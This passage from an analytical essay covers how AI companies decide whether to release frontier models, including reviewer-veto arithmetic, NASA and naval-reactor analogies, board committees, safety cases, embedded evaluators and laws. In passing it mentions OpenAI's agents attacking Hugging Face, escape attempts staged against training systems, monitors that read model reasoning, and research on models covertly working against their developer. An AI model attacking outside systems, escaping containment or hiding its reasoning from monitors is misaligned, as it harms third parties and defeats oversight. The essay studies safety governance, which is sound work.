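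Since then Anthropic has favoured a slowdown that everyone joins. In June it suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on pacing the frontier, and ten days later the company released a new version of its Opus model. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

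Companies that are unwilling to pause alone may also be afraid to pause jointly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that American antitrust law may deter developers from cooperating on safety. One form of cooperation he lists is a joint pause when a model crosses an agreed danger threshold, but he also lists limits on output among the things that could concern regulators. He adds that the mere possibility of legal action can discourage companies even if their fears are unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what the law allows. Although the legal obstacle is real, a company that doesn't want to pause can also use it as a respectable reason to continue.

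### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Before selling shares, a company must publish a prospectus that describes its business and what could go wrong. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, and about 94 of its pages cover risks.

Several of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing concern decisions to withhold a model. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company said that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee it would identify every capability it should restrict. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged new models might arrive too quickly for staff to evaluate and safeguard them.

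Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed that the company had delayed the first stage of training a new base model by more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) adds that the company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

In an earlier draft, Anthropic explained why delay is expensive: new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, and a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, also report that Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear. In one sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted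 to AI research.

These passages show what a delay could cost, but not what Anthropic's leaders will do. Investors can sue a company that fails to disclose a risk, so its lawyers have reason to list everything that might reduce profits.

Outside shareholders will also find it hard to direct Anthropic's leaders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. In June, Axios's *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this status could lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

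Investors can still affect decisions through the share price, which determines what employees' shares are worth and how cheaply the company can raise money. Anthropic's own spending commitments may be a greater source of pressure. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Its customers pay largely for what they use, so if a delayed model reduces use, the company's income falls while its bills stay the same.

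However, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Even without any revenue, that would cover two to three years of the cloud payments if they were spread evenly. The company could therefore afford to hold back a model for several months if its leaders wanted to.

Shareholders would not bear all the harm from a catastrophe either. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. Even perfectly informed shareholders might therefore prefer more risk than the public would accept, like the owners of the invented start-up discussed earlier.

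It is too early to say whether the listing has changed any release decision. While preparing to list, Anthropic withheld Mythos and steadily released other models.

### What employees told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other staff said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

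An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned the delay to its training. The spokesperson also argued that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. This is a fair reply to employees who want to keep powerful models for internal use only, because the Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model.

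The report is good evidence that many employees distrust their leaders, but it is weaker evidence about any particular decision. The sources were anonymous and chose to speak, and they described a fear about the future. At the time, by their own account, both companies were holding back their most powerful models.

If these employees are right, executives are pressing to proceed while staff want to wait, which is the opposite of what the explanation based on units predicts. But the report has little on product and sales staff, who have the strongest interest in an early release.

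### Which predictions fit

The most direct evidence is for pressure from leaders. Where the record shows who set the date of a release described earlier, it was top executives. Leaders were also warned of risks early in at least one case, when two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Competition best explains why a whole company changed course, as Google did after ChatGPT and as Anthropic says it did in 2026. It explains less well why companies in the same market acted differently. In September, OpenAI shelved its new model days after Anthropic released a strong one. If rivals' launches had determined its schedule, OpenAI would have done the opposite.

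Little evidence supports the idea that units are the original source of the haste. Meena's creators did what the theory expects of an ambitious unit, but they failed until a competitor changed their leaders' minds. The theory explains delay better. In 2024, OpenAI's safety staff complained about the rushed tests of GPT-4o, but the launch date didn't move. In September 2026, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers objected. This change fits the theory's prediction about relative power if the staff had gained power in the meantime.

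Too much else changed between those two decisions to be sure why OpenAI's leaders shelved the model. The Hugging Face attack gave the company's safety and research teams new authority to stop work, but it also led state officials to investigate and damaged the company's reputation. OpenAI's leaders had also begun to say publicly that they might need to slow down. Any of these changes could have led them to shelve the model, and the researchers' objection may have persuaded them or only confirmed what they already intended.

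Competition and leadership are just as hard to separate, because a rival's launch changes a release date only if someone in charge decides to respond. A chief executive who feels forced to match a rival and one who simply wants to win would choose the same date. If a product team also argues for that date, all three explanations are partly true.

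## Which arrangements allow a safety review to stop a launch?

A safety review can withstand pressure from a determined product team or chief executive only if the launch requires its approval. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz mathematically compared organisations where a project needs several people's approval with organisations where any one person can approve it.

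### Two reviewers and one boss

Suppose two reviewers judge each system independently, and each approves 20% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones. If both must approve, 4% of unsafe systems (0.2 × 0.2) and 81% of safe ones (0.9 × 0.9) pass. If one approval is enough, a system is blocked only when both reviewers reject it, so 36% of unsafe systems and 99% of safe ones pass.

If 20 of 100 proposed launches are unsafe, requiring approval from two reviewers instead of one stops about three more unsafe launches but also holds back about seven more safe ones. The second reviewer is worth having if an unsafe launch does more than 2.25 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. Adding a third is worthwhile only if an unsafe launch does about ten times as much harm, because few unsafe systems are left to catch. A company may therefore gain more by improving two reviews than by adding others.

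These figures assume that the reviewers are independent. Suppose both answer to a boss who wants to launch, and that on half of all launches she gets both to approve the system regardless of what they found. Then 52% of unsafe systems pass. If she does this on only one launch in six, 20% pass, the same share as with one reviewer she cannot influence. She does not have to order this, because reviewers who depend on her for promotion can guess what she wants.

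### Four tests of a review

The table starts from the rule that both reviewers must agree and changes one condition at a time.

| What goes wrong | Unsafe systems that pass | Safe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 81% |
| A leader launches in half the cases where the reviewers disagree | 20% | 90% |
| A shared boss secures both approvals on one launch in six | 20% | 84% |
| The product team's summary hides the fault in half of unsafe systems | 42.5% | 81% |
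| Haste makes each reviewer pass half of unsafe systems | 25% | 81% |

To stop a launch, a safety review needs a veto, a reporting line and budget independent of the people who want to launch, direct access to the evidence, and enough time.

A veto works only if someone enforces it, and nobody did when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Legal powers are also less effective without the money and staff to use them, as the Pentagon's testing office found when the defence secretary cut its staff.

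### NASA after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money and people. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive a technical requirement. Under this rule, NASA manager Larry Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint he had imposed for six flights before Challenger's last flight.

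NASA had set up the authority under its chief engineer by 2005 and later replaced it with a broader system. In that system, engineers, safety staff and medical staff can each take an objection up a separate chain to the administrator, who runs the agency.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway, arguing in part that waiting would create more schedule pressure later, since the shuttle fleet had to finish the space station before it retired. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter at the station if foam damaged Discovery. The shuttle returned safely.

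The reviewers therefore had no final veto, but Griffin heard their objection and had to answer it openly. In 1986 the objection to Challenger's launch never reached NASA's most senior officials. After a review in February 2009, managers postponed a launch because a valve had broken on an earlier flight. They waited until engineers could show that another broken valve would not endanger the shuttle, so this time nobody had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

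NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. That is weak evidence that the new system made flights safer, because at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights was 67%. It is also hard to tell how much the system delayed launches, because NASA grounded the shuttle for two and a half years after Columbia mainly to redesign the tank and develop ways to inspect and repair the shuttle in orbit.

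### The US Navy's reactors

The board cited the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which Admiral Hyman Rickover built up from the late 1940s, as a model. The programme passes all four tests. Its director serves an eight-year term and holds posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so neither can easily abolish the programme or deprive it of resources. The programme controls reactors from design to disposal, trains their operators and keeps its own inspectors at the shipyards.

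The US Naval Reactors programme does not separate the people who design a reactor from the people who approve it. The arrangement probably works because the director is held responsible for reactor accidents far more than for a ship's delivery date. His eight-year term is also long enough for many mistakes to come to light while he is still in charge, whereas a product manager who changes jobs after a launch may be gone before they do.

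By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, the chance of such a record would be less than 1%. This is much stronger evidence than the shuttle's 22 flights, though cautious designs and well-understood physics also contributed to the record.

The Department of Energy spends roughly $2 billion a year on the programme, but only part of that pays for review, since it also covers reactor design. Protecting one part of a ship can also endanger the rest. In 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. Navy investigators thought that a pipe had probably failed and that the reactor had then shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

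### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk among "three lines of defence". The first line is the managers who run the business, who deal with the risks they create. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and check those managers. The third is internal auditors, who examine whether the other two lines are working and report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive.

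Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues that frontier AI developers need internal auditors. The auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett warns, however, that auditors add friction and that senior managers can capture them.

Internal auditors have good reporting lines and access to evidence, but no veto. They are more likely to find that a company has been cutting reviews short for a year than to stop next week's launch. To stop a launch, they would need a board that acts on what they report.

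Few experts dispute that companies should test models before release. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Risk assessments before deployment and outside audits of models each had 98% support. On average, respondents from AI companies agreed with the proposed practices more strongly than academics did. But a quarter of those asked about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks, answered "I don't know". The survey did not measure respondents' willingness to give up control of a launch date.

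### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has neither a veto nor a separate reporting line, since the company's leaders appoint its members and can reject its advice. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, is stronger. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes a four-person panel that can halt a release, chaired by Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter said it could also ask for a delay until the company added particular safeguards.

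In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee part of their agreements allowing OpenAI to restructure as a profit-making company. OpenAI promised them that safety decisions would come before financial considerations. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that the non-profit is accountable for how the company handled the Hugging Face attack, because safety is the narrow area in which it kept full control.

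Kolter does not sit on the board of the for-profit company, but he may attend its meetings and see the information it receives about safety. This separates him only partly from management, because the foundation owns a large stake in the company and gains when it grows. The committee also seems to depend heavily on what the company chooses to report. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. That wording does not guarantee that every decision will reach either body.

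Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. It is also not publicly known whether the committee had a part in holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain explained that decision in terms of usefulness as well as safety. Weighing both is reasonable for a manager, but it leaves less distance between the reviewers and the product.

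### Safety cases and control over training

A safety case requires the people who want to launch a system to show in writing that it is safe enough. An unfinished test is then a gap in their argument, and the reviewer does not have to prove that the system is dangerous.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documents "should be required" before staff continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear power. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

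The November account also says that OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages. Early in training, when staff know least about a model's behaviour, they depend on isolation and monitoring, and they train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the training system. Once employees start using a model for practical work, the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on limits built into the surrounding software.

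According to IT之家, OpenAI also has a system called the Control Room that can halt further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order, without relying on each project's own shutdown mechanism. The site reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days in September. These powers are useful, but outsiders know little about who may use them over a leader's objection.

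A company can also lose the evidence that a good safety case depends on. OpenAI monitors models partly by reading their written reasoning. If researchers adopt a design that makes this reasoning less informative, reviewers will have less evidence, no matter how much time they get. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had argued against such designs.

### The embedded assessors

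In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate the safety of AI systems, and with Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms:

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to work against the company in secret, and whether OpenAI would notice.
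- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. The two sides have not settled the scope of a second assessment, of the company's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Both sides want a further eight weeks in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.
- Goodfire will examine models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

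OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so, which lets readers know that something is missing, even if they cannot learn what.

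Critics say assessors' access is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, thought OpenAI wanted to walk back an "awkward overpromise".

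Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support most of the article's criticism. The article also gives an example of how lack of time weakens an inquiry. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

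OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. A company also has good reason not to show every outsider its model designs, and it may be sensible to keep a first trial small.

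Even with full access, the assessors could not stop a launch. They can publish an unwelcome report, but it may come out after the release. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so they might all miss a skipped review.

### What the law can compel

A company can also change its own arrangements, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that developers design their tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, not to find as many faults as possible. It calls for independent outside evaluation, citing aviation, medicines and financial auditing, where the law requires it. Aviation is a less reassuring example than it seems, because the regulator approved the 737 MAX without knowing about Boeing's alarming simulator test.

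California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but no official has to approve the release. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law is meant to let companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

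The same Act protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass reports on to their directors, which could get a warning past a manager who wants to suppress it. However, the Act does not cover most other employees, and it does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the people staff may tell.

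Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, which introduces independent audits. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its safety rules can expose a skipped review, and the risk of exposure may deter companies from skipping one. But an audit of past conduct does not delay a launch unless the law makes release depend on the result. In September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills that would help such audits work, according to Lehane (2026) in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. One would create a process for approving independent assessors, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

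The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act still does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so a company decides whether its own review is good enough, and the Commission may order it to restrict or withdraw the model afterwards.

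Several leading AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessment of its safety controls. The accord seems to have led to some outside scrutiny within two months, but it is voluntary, and the government cannot use it to make a company do anything before a release.

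These measures mostly make it more damaging for a company to be caught after a premature launch. None gives an official the routine veto over AI models that aviation regulators have over new airliners. Fear of fines or embarrassment may be enough to stop some companies, but it will deter a leader less if she expects to be first to market and to deal with the consequences later.

### Reviewers have interests too

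A body with a veto may come to value its own power. Rickover campaigned in Congress for nuclear-powered surface ships, which would have given his programme more to do.

Outside assessors depend on the companies they assess for access and sometimes for money, so they may become too friendly with them. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down. People also move between assessors and companies. Among those who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the Californian office that receives reports of AI incidents. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with few experts, and they don't show that these people's advice was biased.

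A company can check whether its reviewers are too cautious by recording what further testing finds in each launch they hold back. In the example of 100 launches, two independent reviewers who must both approve a launch hold back about 34, of which 19 are unsafe. If further testing confirmed a serious fault in only two of the 34, the reviewers would probably be too strict. If it confirmed a serious fault in all 34, they might be stopping only the obvious cases. The company could then correct their standards without taking away their veto.

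NASA's handling of Discovery in 2006 suggests a compromise for organisations that find an absolute veto too rigid. The head of the organisation may overrule the reviewers, but has to do so personally and put the reasons on record. A chief executive would be less likely to overrule a serious objection if the board, and later a court, could read her reasons.

### Moving the risk indoors

A strict gate at public release may also increase the danger inside the company. A company that cannot sell a model for three months can still use it to write code and help build its successor, so the gate makes internal use relatively more attractive. Employees may then have a powerful model with broad access for longer, while outsiders know less about it.

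The obvious remedy is to set conditions for internal use as well. According to Lehane, OpenAI introduced a compulsory test of GPT-6 Astra's alignment before giving more of its staff access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for compulsory outside testing and for risk assessments that cover internal use.

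*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a legal requirement that developers use each saved version of a model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. This period would be ten days at first and might grow to 90. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if the company needed a corrected model to counter one that was already doing harm.

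A fixed wait protects reviewers from a leader who wants to shorten their tests, and outsiders can easily check whether the company observed it. It does not ensure that the company uses the time well, and fourteen days may be too short to find faults as well hidden as some of GPT-4's. The proposal would let developers continue training during the wait so that they have no reason to submit fewer versions for testing. It would also allow testing from the first day, so the wait would not protect against incidents during tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.
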